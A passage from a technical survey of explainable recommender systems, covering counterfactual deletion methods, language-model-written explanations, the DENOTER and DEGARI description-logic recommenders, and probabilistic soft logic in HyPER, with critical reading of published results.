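Magnini and colleagues avoid false explanations by using the extracted rules to make the recommendations. They combine the rules about a user's taste with rules from a nutrition expert, and a recipe has to satisfy both. In their example, the expert wants a lunch with rice, chicken and a vegetable but no salt. The user likes recipes with rice, chicken and peas but no broccoli. A logic program can derive that paella meets both sets of conditions.

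Because the rules now select the recommendations, the derivation of each recommendation is also its explanation. In one case, the system recommends Sweet Pongal, an Indian rice dish, to user 1 because a rule selects it for containing milk and sugar. If the network would have rejected the dish, the user gets a different recommendation than the network would have given, but the explanation is still true.

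Recommending recipes with the rules instead of the networks reduces accuracy. Across six meals, users liked an average of about 74% of the recipes that the rules recommended, compared with about 85% when the networks chose under the same expert rules. The number of disliked recipes therefore rises from about 15 to 26 in every hundred, though Magnini and colleagues call the loss negligible. The loss was uneven. The share of liked recipes fell from 95% to 69% for user 2 but rose slightly for users 9 and 12. The worst result was a tuna salad lunch for user 7, where the share fell from 90% to 19%.

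The experiments involved no real people, and the synthetic tastes depend only on which ingredients a recipe contains. Rules about ingredients probably fit these tastes better than they would fit real ones, since people also care about how a dish is cooked. The experiments also simplified the experts' advice, reducing "80 g of raw rice" to "rice".

### Deleting items until the recommendation changes

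A deletion method works on the recommender itself rather than on a model that imitates it. It removes films from Ana's history until the recommended film drops off her list, then reports which ones it removed: "If you had not watched B and D, you would not have got this film." Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. Anyone with access to the recommender can check it by removing the same films and running the recommender again.

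A correct explanation can still be incomplete. In the earlier example, the recommendation depends on both A and B, so deleting either one removes it. This gives two equally short explanations, and neither shows Ana that the two films matter only in combination. If either film alone were enough to keep the recommendation, deleting only A would change nothing, even though A supports the recommendation as much as B does. The explanation would then have to name both films.

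Finding the shortest explanation also takes a lot of computation. A history of 100 films contains 161,700 sets of three, so practical methods estimate which films matter most and delete those. ACCENT estimates how the scores would change if certain items were missing from the training data. LXR trains a separate model in advance to pick out the important items.

*From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) re-tested eleven explanation methods under the same conditions. The table shows how often two of these methods pushed an item out of a matrix factorisation recommender's top three, and how many items they deleted on average.

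| Dataset | ACCENT: success | ACCENT: deletions | LXR: success | LXR: deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Fashion | 26% | 0.5 | 74% | 1.8 |
| Yahoo | 27% | 0.9 | 71% | 2.5 |
| MovieLens 1M | 18% | 1.0 | 81% | 11.2 |

ACCENT's explanations are short but usually fail to remove the item. LXR's usually succeed, but they name 11 films on the film data. For recommenders that work on the whole network of users and items, explanations can become impractically large. C2Explainer succeeded 98% of the time on MovieLens 1M, but it changed about 222,000 user-item links in a dataset with 575,000 interactions.

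Cahlik, Mohammadi and colleagues (2026), in *From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives*, report a very different result for ACCENT on the same film data. It succeeded 99% of the time, with an average of 10.4 deletions. They used a neural recommender instead of matrix factorisation, required only that the film leave the top five, and allowed up to 50 deletions. ACCENT's success rate seems to depend heavily on how many deletions it is allowed, so the rate means little without the number of deletions.

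Short explanations were rare in the experiment. The seven methods tested averaged between 10 and 21 deletions, and at most 7% of the successful explanations named fewer than three films. The methods may have missed shorter explanations. But if these averages are typical, the three titles that fit on a screen will seldom be enough to explain a recommendation.

The films in a deletion method's explanation may also surprise the user. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Counterfactual Explanations using Large Language Models* (2025) found that ACCENT's explanations can lean towards popular items, even for people who mostly watch niche films. This may be a flaw in ACCENT, or it may correctly reflect a recommender that relies on popular films. If it does reflect the recommender, a more balanced list would please users more but be less faithful to how the recommender works.

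### Deletion as a test of other explanations

Deletion can also measure the quality of explanations from other sources. Yao, Wang and Li (2022), in *Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems*, start with a recommended film and a few films from the user's history that supposedly explain it. They remove those films from the training data, train the recommender again, and compute

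score of the best other film − score of the recommended film.

If the recommended film now scores 0.71 and the best other film 0.78, the result is +0.07, and the recommended film has lost first place. If it still leads 0.80 to 0.74, the result is −0.06. A higher value means the recommendation depended more on the films in the explanation. Retraining a large recommender for every explanation is slow, so Yao and colleagues also tested a shortcut that updates only the user's vector.

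They then checked whether people prefer explanations that score well. In an online survey of 400 people, each question showed an imaginary history of nine popular films, a recommendation from a matrix factorisation model, and three films from the history as the explanation. Participants rated 12 explanations from 1 to 5 in seven respects. The table shows how strongly three automatic scores correlated with some of these ratings.

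| Rating | Deletion score | Similarity of the films' vectors | Overlap in genre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps you understand why we recommend this film | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.36 |
| Helps you decide whether to watch it | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| Increases your trust in the system | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.33 |
| Helps you understand how the system works | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.46 |

The deletion score had the highest correlation in six of the seven respects. However, each correlation is based on the average ratings of only 12 explanations, too few to distinguish 0.44 from 0.31 with any confidence. People also rated the explanation with the highest deletion score above the one with the lowest, for example 4.1 compared with 3.6 for understanding why the system recommended the film. That comparison involves only two explanations, so the films themselves may account for part of the difference.

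The exception in the last row shows why people's ratings of an explanation are a poor check on whether it is true. Participants felt that they understood how the system worked when the films shared a genre, and several said so in comments, but the recommender had learned only from film ratings and had no information about genres. The deletion score is a better check, whether or not people like the result.

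Nguyen and colleagues use a version of the test that needs no retraining. They delete a user's history in ten steps, starting with the items an explanation ranks as most important, and record the share of steps at which the recommended item is still in the top three. They then repeat this starting with the least important items. If the ranking is right, the first share should be low and the second high.

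| Method | MovieLens 1M: most important first | MovieLens 1M: least important first | Amazon Fashion: most important first | Amazon Fashion: least important first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME-RS | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| SHAP | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| ACCENT | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| LXR | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.18 |

On the film data, all four rankings are informative, and LIME-RS does well despite its simple linear surrogate. On the fashion data, the LIME-RS and ACCENT rankings make practically no difference. Customers there averaged only five or six purchases each, so deleting almost any purchase displaces the recommended item.

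These figures are averages over the deletion of a user's entire history, but an explanation shows the user only a few titles. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (2025) therefore adds measures for a fixed number of items, such as how far the recommender's confidence falls when the top few are removed. These measures are closer to what a user would want to know about an explanation that names three films.

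### Explanations written by language models

A list of ten or twenty deleted films is tedious to read, so Cahlik and colleagues had three small language models summarise the lists. Each model received the genres and release years of up to 20 deleted films and up to 20 films that had stayed in the history. They withheld the titles so that the models could not use information about the films from their training. Each summary completed a sentence starting "Because you watched", and a typical one was "comedy and drama films from 1990s".

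The researchers trained a classifier on human judgements to predict whether a summary fits a given film. Depending on the deletion method and the language model, the summaries fitted 29% to 52% of the deleted films. They fitted the deleted films only 7 to 22 percentage points more often than the remaining films. A second classifier assessed the language and rated 59% to 91% of the summaries as acceptable.

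One summary, "comedy films from 1980s and 1990s", passed the language test but fitted only 25% of the deleted films, the ones that mattered, compared with 45% of the rest. Further training on preferred examples improved the match in nearly every case, though it sometimes made the language worse. Cahlik and colleagues conclude that the summaries remain grounded in the deletions. The scores only partly support this, because they measure how well a description fits the deleted films, not whether deleting all the comedies from the 1990s would change the recommendation.

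Other systems give the language model even less information. According to *FIRE* (2025), developers commonly train a model to write a review like one a user might write, and present it as the explanation. A plausible review of a hotel does not reveal why the recommender picked that hotel. *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models* (2025) tested systems that generate text explanations and found large gaps between how well the explanations are written and how accurate they are. The test compares the text with the available evidence about users and items, so an explanation could pass by stating a true fact that played no part in the recommendation, such as that the hotel has a pool.

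In the film experiment by Wardatzky and colleagues, language models of different sizes mentioned the recommender's actual path, the real reason for the recommendation, whenever the prompt contained it. ARES, a rule-based system covered later, similarly uses a language model to put its derivations into words. An opaque recommender, however, often provides no readable reason to include in the prompt.

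Language models can also make recommendations themselves and then explain them. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such explanations are unlikely to be faithful, because the model writes them the same way as any other text and has no access to how it reached its recommendation. Asking for an explanation may also change the recommendation.

Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, tested whether language models correctly identify the features that influence their recommendations. Eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models read 100 synthetic client profiles with 18 features each, recommended one of 13 financial advisers for each client, and named the three features that had influenced the choice most. The researchers then changed one feature at a time to a very different value and counted how often the recommendation changed. In a second test, they kept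 one feature, masked the other 17, and counted how often the recommendation stayed the same.

The models' explanations were partly accurate. Changing the feature listed first altered the recommendation 73% of the time, compared with 48% for the feature listed third. But in 58% of the responses, at least one unlisted feature mattered more than the weakest of the three listed. This was true in both tests.

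The 58% figure probably overstates the problem. The researchers tried each change only three times and compared the weakest of three features with the strongest of fifteen, so an omitted feature was more likely to look stronger by chance. In the masking test, GPT-5.4 omitted a stronger feature in 76% of its responses without reasoning, but in 40% with high reasoning effort. Even then, a client who reads three reasons cannot tell whether a more important one is missing.

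### The argument for leaving the model alone

Post-hoc methods have advantages even if much of this criticism is right. As Fossemò and colleagues point out, these methods do not alter the recommender, so they do not reduce its accuracy, whereas transparent systems are often less accurate. For example, keeping the networks in the nutrition recommender would have avoided the drop from 85% to 74%. A surrogate can also help uncover prejudice in a model already in use, even if the data behind it are no longer available. Speed is rarely an obstacle for the simpler methods. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, LIME-RS took about 0.03 seconds per explanation on MovieLens 1M, and LXR took 0.002 seconds once trained.

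Many of these methods also have the advantage of working with any recommender, though not equally well with each. Nguyen and colleagues found that LXR performed best on the fashion data with matrix factorisation and with one type of neural network. With DiffRec, which builds its recommendations by gradually removing noise, LIME-RS performed best by a wide margin. A service that replaces its recommender would have to test its explanations again.

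An imperfect explanation is also more useful to some people than to others. A developer who suspects that a recommender treats a group of users unfairly can use a surrogate to find a possible cause and then test it on the recommender itself. Ana can't run such a test, but the service could run one for her. Before telling her that she got a film because of three others, it could rerun the recommender without those three in her history and show the explanation only if the film disappears from her list. She could then rely on the explanations she sees, but she would seldom get one if most recommendations depend on ten or more films.

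## DENOTER and DEGARI: recommending by combining concepts in a description logic

Researchers at the University of Turin have built two recommenders that derive their choices from readable rules. DENOTER, built with the Italian public broadcaster RAI, creates new film and television genres by combining existing ones. DEGARI combines emotions in the same way, mainly to recommend works of art. Both are content-based, meaning they recommend items whose descriptions fit the new category. Both use T-CL (typicality-based compositional logic), which extends description logic, an older kind of formal language.

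### Description logic and exceptions

A description logic states how concepts relate to each other and which individuals belong to them. Lieto and Pozzato (2018), in *A Description Logic Framework for Commonsense Conceptual Combination*, give an example that includes these lines:

- PhDStudent ⊑ Student (every PhD student is a student)
- Student ⊓ Worker ⊑ TaxPayer (every student who works is a taxpayer)
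- PhDStudent(max) and Worker(max) (Max is a PhD student and a worker)

The symbol ⊑ means that every member of the concept on the left also belongs to the concept on the right, and ⊓ means "and". A program called a reasoner can derive from these lines that Max is a student and therefore a taxpayer.

Statements of this kind allow no exceptions. Suppose a knowledge base states that all athletes are fit, that all sumo wrestlers are athletes, and that no sumo wrestler is fit. It follows that there are no sumo wrestlers. T-CL keeps exceptionless statements, which it calls rigid properties, and adds typical properties of the form

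p :: T(C) ⊑ D.

T(C) stands for the most normal members of the concept C, and p is a number above 0.5 and no higher than 1. For example, 0.8 :: T(Athlete) ⊑ Fit means that athletes are normally fit, with a degree of 0.8. More specific statements take precedence over general ones. If sumo wrestlers are athletes who are normally not fit, it follows that Hiroyuki, a typical sumo wrestler, is not fit. Irrelevant details don't change the conclusion, so a bald athlete is still normally fit.

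The meaning of p is less clear. Gliozzi, Lieto and colleagues (2024) say in *Description Logics for Commonsense Concept Combination* that it can mean either how strongly we believe that typical Cs are Ds or how few exceptions the property has. Lieto and Pozzato treat how to obtain values of p from data as outside the scope of their paper. DENOTER needs these values and uses word frequencies to obtain them.

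### Scenarios

A scenario accepts some of the typical properties and leaves out the others. Take the rigid property that sumo wrestlers are athletes, together with three typical ones:

1. Athletes are fit (0.8).
2. Sumo wrestlers are not fit (0.8).
3. Athletes are young (0.95).

There are eight scenarios, because each typical property can be in or out. T-CL treats the properties as independent, so the probability of a scenario is the product of p for every property it accepts and 1 − p for every property it omits. The scenario with properties 1 and 3 but not 2 has a probability of

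0.8 × 0.95 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.152.

In this scenario sumo wrestlers are also fit, since nothing makes them an exception. The most probable scenario includes all three properties and has a probability of 0.608. Each additional typical property doubles the number of scenarios, but Lieto and Pozzato prove that reasoning in T-CL is in the same complexity class as reasoning in the description logic it extends.

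### The pet fish

T-CL uses scenarios to combine concepts. The standard puzzle about combining concepts in cognitive science is the pet fish. A typical pet is furry and warm and a typical fish is greyish, but a typical pet fish is none of these, so merging the two lists of properties gives the wrong result.

T-CL treats one concept as the head, which dominates the combination, and the other as the modifier. "Fish" is the head in "pet fish". The example has one rigid property (all fish live in water) and six typical ones.

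| Fish (head) | Pet (modifier) |
|---|---|
| Scaly (0.8) | Loved by kids (0.9) |
| Not affectionate (0.8) | Affectionate (0.9) |
| Greyish (0.6) | Does not live in water (0.9) |

The procedure first discards every scenario that contains a contradiction, such as a pet fish that does not live in water. It then goes through the rest from the most to the least probable. It rejects as trivial any scenario that keeps all the properties of the head, because the combination should be somewhat surprising. It also rejects any scenario that takes a property from the modifier when the head has a conflicting one. The first scenario that is not rejected becomes the description of the new concept. The calculation for the pet fish is as follows.

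| Properties in the scenario | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Greyish, scaly, affectionate, loved by kids | 0.78% | Rejected: "affectionate" overrides the head |
| Scaly, affectionate, loved by kids | 0.52% | Rejected for the same reason |
| Greyish, scaly, not affectionate, loved by kids | 0.35% | Rejected as trivial |
| Scaly, not affectionate, loved by kids | 0.23% | Selected |

The resulting pet fish is scaly, loved by kids and not affectionate, which seems reasonable. But the two rejection rules influenced this result more than the probabilities did, since they eliminated three scenarios with higher probabilities. The procedure drops "greyish" because the head concept must lose a property and this is its least certain one. The knowledge base has no information about the colour of pet fish. The procedure also cannot conclude that pet fish are typically red, because it can only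 choose among the properties of the original concepts.

### From word counts to Kids-Drama

*A Knowledge-Based System for the Dynamic Generation and Classification of Novel Contents* (Chiodino, Di Luccio and colleagues, 2020) applied this procedure to RaiPlay, RAI's streaming platform. DENOTER starts with ten basic genres, including comedy, thriller and kids. A crawler collects the descriptions of all the programmes in a genre, drops words such as articles, prepositions and proper names, and counts the rest. Up to five words with a frequency above 0.5 become the genre's typical properties, and each word's frequency serves as its p. RAI's experts added some rigid properties by hand. For instance, programmes for kids must not contain blood, because of legal restrictions.

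Suppose a viewer picks kids and drama as favourite genres. Chiodino and colleagues describe the two genres like this:

| | Kids | Drama |
|---|---|---|
| Rigid | No sex, no homicide | No happiness |
| Typical | Queen (0.72), world (0.64), adventure (0.62), no dead person (0.60) | Homicide (0.85), life (0.83), dead person (0.70) |

Homicide is the strongest typical property of drama, but the rigid properties of the kids genre rule it out. With a limit of four typical properties, the combined genre has life (0.83), queen (0.72), dead person (0.70) and world (0.64). It also inherits all three rigid exclusions.

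This result is hard to reproduce from the rules of T-CL. If kids were the head, its property "no dead person" would block "dead person". If drama is the head, the new genre keeps both typical properties that drama has left after homicide is removed. Lieto and Pozzato's rule would seem to reject that combination as trivial. DENOTER runs a variant of the original program and limits the number of properties, which may explain the difference.

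DENOTER recommends programmes by comparing their descriptions with the new genre. A programme belongs to Kids-Drama if its description satisfies all the rigid properties and contains at least 30% of the typical ones, which means at least two when there are four. DENOTER then ranks the qualifying programmes by the sum of the frequencies of the matching words in each programme's description.

| Programme | Life | Queen | Dead person | Total |
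|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Eneide" | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.90 |
| "Raccontami" | 0.62 | 0.60 | – | 1.22 |

"Eneide" therefore comes first. Written out in full, the explanation for the viewer would be:

1. You chose kids and drama.
2. A typical programme in the combined genre involves life, a queen, a dead person and the world, and never sex, homicide or happiness.
3. The description of "Eneide" mentions life, a queen and a dead person, and none of the excluded things.
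4. Three of the four typical properties are present, and the genre requires at least 30%.
5. "Eneide" has a higher total than "Raccontami".

This is an explanation by construction, and the viewer can dispute any line of it. However, line 3 tests only the programme's description, so a programme passes "no homicide" if its description doesn't mention homicide, even if one happens on screen. The same applies to the legal rule about blood.

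### Frequencies that cannot be frequencies

Chiodino and colleagues present DENOTER as a white-box recommender, but its first step is hard to follow. They define the frequency of a word in a genre as the number of times it occurs divided by the total occurrences of all significant words in that genre's descriptions. These frequencies add up to 1, so at most one word can exceed 0.5. In a text with 50 significant words, a word would have to occur at least 26 times to exceed 0.5.

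Yet the frequencies of "queen", "world" and "adventure" all exceed 0.6 in the kids genre. The same definition applies to single programmes, where the three frequencies for "Eneide" add up to 1.90. It is also unclear how the crawler could produce 0.60 for "no dead person", since it counts only words that are present.

Perhaps the numbers are the share of descriptions that contain the word. That would allow several high values, but it doesn't fit the religious genre, where "God" has a value of 0.9 instead of 1 even though it appears in all three titles. The printed values may only be illustrations. Either way, a reader can check how the logic gets from 0.72 and 0.83 to a recommendation, but can't check where those two numbers came from.

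### Testing DENOTER

The first test checked whether the new genres contained anything. Of RaiPlay's 4,612 items, an average of 180 (3.9%) fitted each new genre.

In the second test, 20 psychology and computer science students at the University of Turin each named a pair of favourite genres and rated the top five programmes in the resulting combination. They gave 122 recommendations an average of 6.5 on a scale from 1 to 10, one point above the middle. Averages for the combinations ranged from 4.6 for fantasy-comedy to 9 for romance-comedy. The same pair could also score differently when the order was reversed, with musical-comedy getting 7.2 and comedy-musical 4.6. But there were 18 combinations for 20 students, so many of these averages probably come from one person.

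Three experts from RAI then saw a demonstration and raised three problems:

- Some descriptions did not match the programme. The text for an episode might give the plot of the whole series, for example.
- Some recommendations were films or episodes from before the 1960s, which the students had not expected.
- Users could not exclude genres they disliked.

Chiodino and colleagues reply that the first two problems come from RaiPlay's catalogue, not from DENOTER. This is a fair defence of the logic, but the viewer still gets a poor recommendation, supported by a valid derivation from a misleading description.

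The study did not compare the recommendations with those from collaborative filtering or any other recommender. A score of 6.5 could be better or worse than the students would have given RaiPlay's most popular programmes. The students also rated only the recommendations, so the test provides no evidence on whether the explanations helped them.

### DEGARI: from genres to emotions

*A Commonsense Reasoning Framework for Explanatory Emotion Attribution, Generation and Re-classification* (Lieto, Pozzato and colleagues, 2021) presents DEGARI, which uses emotions instead of genres. DEGARI follows the psychologist Robert Plutchik, who arranged eight basic emotions in a wheel: joy, trust, fear, surprise, sadness, disgust, anger and anticipation. Any two that are not opposites form a compound emotion, which gives 24 compounds. For instance, joy and trust make love, and joy and fear make guilt.

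The typical properties of a basic emotion are words from a lexicon of nearly 10,000 English words, in which crowdworkers had judged how intensely each word expresses an emotion. DEGARI takes the six highest-scoring words for each emotion. This avoids DENOTER's problem with frequencies, because intensity scores do not have to add up to 1. T-CL then combines the emotions in the same way as genres. The result for guilt is

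- from joy: happiness (0.98), bliss (0.97) and celebrating (0.97)
- from fear: torture (0.98), terrorist (0.97) and horrific (0.97).

None of these words has much to do with guilt. DEGARI uses the same 30% threshold as DENOTER, so it would label a painting with guilt if the description contained any two of the six words, such as "happiness" and "bliss".

The system prints an explanation for each classification. For example, it classifies the Italian series "È arrivata la felicità" ("Happiness has arrived") as delight, which combines joy and surprise. The explanation begins "instance's description has the following word(s) in common with category prototype" and lists "surprise" and "happiness". The published description of delight has five words, and "surprise" is not among them. It may be missing from the published list, since with it the series would match two of six words and pass the threshold.

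Lieto and colleagues ran DEGARI on three collections: ArsMeteo, an online art portal whose users tag the works; RaiPlay; and WikiArt Emotions, a set of artworks that crowdworkers had labelled with emotions from a fixed list. For some of the labels, the table shows how many items received each one.

| Emotion | ArsMeteo (9,171 items) | RaiPlay (4,612 items) | WikiArt (4,105 items) |
|---|---|---|---|
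| Love (joy and trust) | 24 | 72 | 1,618 |
| Guilt (joy and fear) | 24 | 73 | 1,618 |
| Pride (anger and joy) | 20 | 72 | 1,618 |
| Morbidness (disgust and joy) | 25 | 70 | 1,618 |
| Remorse (disgust and sadness) | 31 | 20 | 0 |
| At least one compound emotion | 166 | 235 | 2,434 |

DEGARI covers 59% of WikiArt but only about 5% of RaiPlay and 2% of ArsMeteo, and it could not recommend the remaining items in those two collections. Lieto and colleagues attribute the difference to the descriptions, because WikiArt's labels are already names of emotions. Even so, 15 of the 31 categories they tested on WikiArt stayed empty. The counts for love, guilt, pride and morbidness are identical on WikiArt and nearly identical on RaiPlay, which suggests that the words for joy alone determined all four counts.

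Two further experiments changed parts of the system. Removing the preference for the head reduced the number of classifications by 59–65%. This shows that the preference affects the output, but not that it improves the labels. The other experiment replaced the lexicon with words from a different model of emotions. Lieto and colleagues conclude that DEGARI depends relatively little on the choice of lexicon. But their new figures for RaiPlay and WikiArt are identical, in the same order, to the first ten rows of the original results, which belong to different emotions. This looks like a copying error. Only the ArsMeteo figures are usable, and they show that DEGARI labelled more works with every emotion compared when it used the new lexicon. For one version of guilt, the number doubled from 22 to 44.

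In an online study, 44 people each rated how well DEGARI's top label fitted each of ten items. The average rating was 6.32 out of 10, and the median was 7. The study used the items DEGARI ranked highest for each emotion, so typical labels may fit less well.

Participants also chose further emotions for each item. DEGARI had proposed 127 additional labels, and 28 of them (22%) matched a participant's choice. Lieto and colleagues consider this a good result for labels that were not DEGARI's first choice. But the participants had chosen 1,065 emotions for 30 items, about 35 per item, so there were many chances for a match.

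### DEGARI 2.0 in a museum

The second version, *DEGARI 2.0* (Lieto, Pozzato and colleagues, 2022), recommends works from the Gallery of Modern Art in Turin. Visitors use an app to choose up to three artworks and add comments, hashtags or emojis. The system then suggests other works with the same emotion, a similar one (a neighbour on Plutchik's wheel) or the opposite. The aim is to show people art outside their usual preferences. *A sensemaking system for grouping and suggesting stories from multiple affective viewpoints* (Lieto, Striani and colleagues, 2023) extends this to the stories that other visitors have made from the artworks.

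The researchers worked with the Turin Institute for the Deaf. For most deaf users, written Italian is a second language after sign language, so the app uses little text. In the main study, 74 deaf participants rated 91 recommendations on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Recommended work has | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| The same emotion | 5.78 |
| A similar emotion | 6.23 |
| The opposite emotion | 5.25 |
| All recommendations | 5.79 |

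Lieto and colleagues suggest that opposite emotions scored low because people resist suggestions that go against their preferences. The score could also be low because the emotions were wrong in the first place.

A single word seems to be enough for DEGARI 2.0 to assign a full set of six emotions to a painting. It gives "Back to the barn" exactly the six compound emotions that contain anger: aggressiveness, contempt, dominance, envy, outrage and pride. It gives "Farmers in the sun" the six that contain sadness. The explanations name one word each, "brutality" for the first painting and "tragic" for the second.

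Lieto and colleagues compare these labels with those of SenticNet 7, a system that uses neural language models to detect emotions in text. SenticNet 7 found joy and calmness in "Back to the barn". Across the museum's works, it used 13 kinds of emotion and DEGARI 2.0 used 28, which Lieto and colleagues take as a sign that DEGARI 2.0 makes finer distinctions. But if one angry word adds six labels, the higher number is little evidence of how well the system tells emotions apart.

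A comparison with the deaf participants' own labels is also less favourable than it first appears. The reported "total overlapping" of 45.94% is just the number of emotions DEGARI proposed (34) divided by the number the users gave (74). More informatively, at least one of DEGARI's emotions was also on the users' list in 58% of cases, or 83% if related emotions count as matches.

### How clear the explanations were

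Ten other deaf participants judged the explanations. They saw 11 works, each with an emotion and the word that had triggered it, and rated how clear it was why the system had assigned that emotion. The 54 ratings had a mean of 5.81 out of 10. The table shows five of the works.

| Work | Trigger word | Emotion | Mean clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Miracle (Holocaust)" | Tragedy | Despair | 8.00 |
| "I funerali di Tiziano" (Titian's funeral) | Horror | Hope | 7.50 |
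| "Back to the barn" | Brutality | Aggressiveness | 5.00 |
| "Angles" | Torture | Awe | 4.25 |
| "La ragazza rossa" (The red girl) | Truth | Hope | 4.00 |

As expected, participants understood why "tragedy" leads to despair. The link from "horror" to hope is much harder to see, yet this explanation got the second-highest rating. That rating may be due to chance, since each work got about five ratings, or people may have judged whether the word suited the picture.

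Lieto and colleagues also compared the average rating of the explanations (5.81) with that of the emotions (5.84). Because the averages were practically the same, they concluded that liking the recommendations does not affect how clear people find the explanations. The comparison cannot support this conclusion, because two sets of ratings can have the same average whether or not the same works score high in both.

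In the discussion afterwards, which was more informative, participants said that knowing the trigger words increased their trust in the system and made them think more about the emotions in the art. They asked for more than one word where possible, and for the passage where the word appeared. Some wanted pictures next to the words, but others objected that no picture clearly represents a word like "truth". They proposed short clips of a person signing the word instead.

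### Does explainability come for free?

Lieto and colleagues wrote of the first DEGARI that explainability "comes for free" with a logic-based approach. Their argument is that the classification depends only on which words match, so the program just has to store the matches and print them. Lieto, Pozzato and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Methods Meet XAI*, add that neural systems such as SenticNet 7 have no built-in explanations of this kind. The claim holds for producing the list of words, since DEGARI doesn't need a surrogate, deletion of items or a language model, and it did use the words it prints in the classification.

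However, the list covers only the last step. In one example, DEGARI 2.0 labels "Miracle (Holocaust)" with remorse because the museum's description contains the word "tragic". To find out why "tragic" counts towards remorse, a visitor would need the crowdworkers' scores, the rule that selects the top words for disgust and sadness, and the scenario that T-CL chose. The system could display all of this, as Lieto and colleagues point out, but somebody would still have to put it in a form that museum visitors can read.

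The example also may not meet the 30% threshold. One matching word is enough only if the emotion has three typical words or fewer. The published explanation lists "heartbreaking", "mournful" and "tragic" for remorse, followed by "etc.", so there are probably more than three. Either the system found other matches and did not show them, or it applied a different rule from the one in the paper.

The researchers chose the 30% threshold by trying different values and keeping the one that best balanced too many classifications against too few, rather than deriving it from the logic. For an emotion with six typical words, every threshold from 17% to 33% has nearly the same effect, because two matches are enough to meet it. At 34%, an item would need three matches, and "È arrivata la felicità" would no longer be classified as delight. The printed explanation would not help a developer find out why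 the series had disappeared, because it includes neither the threshold nor how close the series was to it.

### Learning typical properties from data

Many of these problems start with the typical properties, which come from catalogue texts or a general lexicon. Recent work tries to learn them from data instead. *Learning typicality inclusions in a probabilistic description logic for concept combination* (Gliozzi, Pozzato and Valese, 2026) adapts CN2, an algorithm that learns if-then rules for sorting examples into classes. The adapted version describes the classes by typical properties with probabilities, which T-CL can use.

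They illustrate the method on two small standard datasets, Iris (flower measurements) and Zoo (animal features), and then apply it to GTZAN, a collection of songs sorted by genre. As in DENOTER, T-CL combines the learned genres into new ones, and the system reclassifies the songs accordingly. The researchers call the results encouraging. An earlier version by Gliozzi and Pozzato (2024), also titled *Learning Typicality Inclusions in a Probabilistic Description Logic for Concept Combination*, also covered the "Adult" dataset.

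This gives p a source in the data, which the printed definitions for DENOTER do not provide. Whether the explanations stay readable depends on the table's columns. "Has feathers" is a good atom for describing birds, but if the columns for songs are acoustic measurements, a typical property of jazz might be a frequency range that means nothing to most listeners.

### Could usage statistics produce the same categories?

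Chiodino and colleagues argue that DENOTER can represent principles behind people's preferences that "cannot be derived" from analysing content or comparing similar users. Lieto and colleagues make almost the same claim for DEGARI's emotions. There is a good case for this claim, because nobody has watched a programme under the label Kids-Drama, so no statistics about that genre exist. DENOTER can define the genre, describe it in words and assign programmes to it before anyone has used it. Editors can also add their own requirements, such as the ban on blood, in the same language as the learned properties. The three RAI experts thought the approach could help viewers discover programmes outside their usual range.

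Collaborative filtering cannot derive the genre and its description, though it may well recommend the same programmes. If many people who watch both kids' programmes and dramas have enjoyed "Eneide", matrix factorisation can recommend it to the next such viewer without any concept of Kids-Drama. DENOTER's genres also start from statistics, namely word counts in programme descriptions.

An experiment could measure how much the logic contributes by having the same viewers rate programmes from DENOTER, a collaborative recommender, and a plain search for the most common words of their two favourite genres, without knowing which system recommended each programme. The Turin studies include no such comparison. Without the plain search in particular, they cannot show how much of DENOTER's 6.5 comes from T-CL and how much from the words alone.

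## HyPER: weighted rules that include other users' ratings

The rules in DENOTER and DEGARI refer only to descriptions of the items, so they can't take into account that people with similar taste enjoyed a film. *HyPER* (Kouki, Fakhraei and colleagues, 2015) presented a hybrid recommender whose rules cover similar users, similar items, item descriptions, friendships and the output of other recommenders. The rules are written in probabilistic soft logic (PSL), a language for rules that usually hold but have exceptions.

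### Partly true atoms and partly broken rules

In ordinary logic an atom is either true or false. In PSL it has a truth value between 0 and 1, which suits things that come in degrees, such as ratings and similarities. Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2015), in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*, calculate with these values as follows:

- x and y = max(x + y − 1, 0)
- x or y = min(x + y, 1)
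- not x = 1 − x

When every value is exactly 0 or 1, the results are the same as in ordinary logic.

Take the rule that similar users rate alike:

*If Carla is similar to Ana and Carla rates the film highly, then Ana rates the film highly.*

Suppose Carla's similarity to Ana is 0.9 and Carla's rating is 0.8. The "if" part of the rule, called the body, then has a truth value of 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. The rule is satisfied if its conclusion is at least as true as its body. A predicted rating of 0.5 for Ana falls short by 0.2, so it costs 0.2 times the weight of the rule. A prediction of 0.7 or more costs nothing. In general,

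penalty = weight × max(body − conclusion, 0),

and developers can choose to square the shortfall before multiplying it by the weight.

This copy of the rule can raise Ana's predicted rating but never lower it. If Carla had rated the film 0.2, the body would be 0.1 and almost any prediction would satisfy the rule. Her low rating would lower Ana's predicted rating only if the rule also applied from Ana to Carla.

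HyPER simplifies this by setting the similarity to 1 if Carla is among Ana's 50 nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. If she is, the value of the body is Carla's rating of 0.8, and a prediction of 0.5 adds a penalty of 0.3 times the rule's weight.

### Finding all the ratings together

Each PSL rule is a template. The program copies it for every combination of users and items the rule applies to, and all the copies share one weight. The program then looks for the values of the unknown ratings that give the lowest total penalty.

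Squaring the penalties makes a difference when rules conflict. Suppose the rule about Carla, with weight 2, pulls Ana's rating up to 0.7, while a rule with weight 1 pulls it down to her average of 0.4. With plain penalties, the heavier rule alone determines the prediction, which is 0.7. With squared penalties, the total is 2(0.7 − y)² + (y − 0.4)², which is lowest at a compromise of y = 0.6.

The unknown ratings also affect each other. Suppose neither Ana nor Ben has rated a certain film, and three rules apply, each with a weight of 1 and a squared penalty:

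- Ana's rating should be close to her average, 0.4.
- Ben likes thrillers and the film is a thriller, so his rating should be 1.
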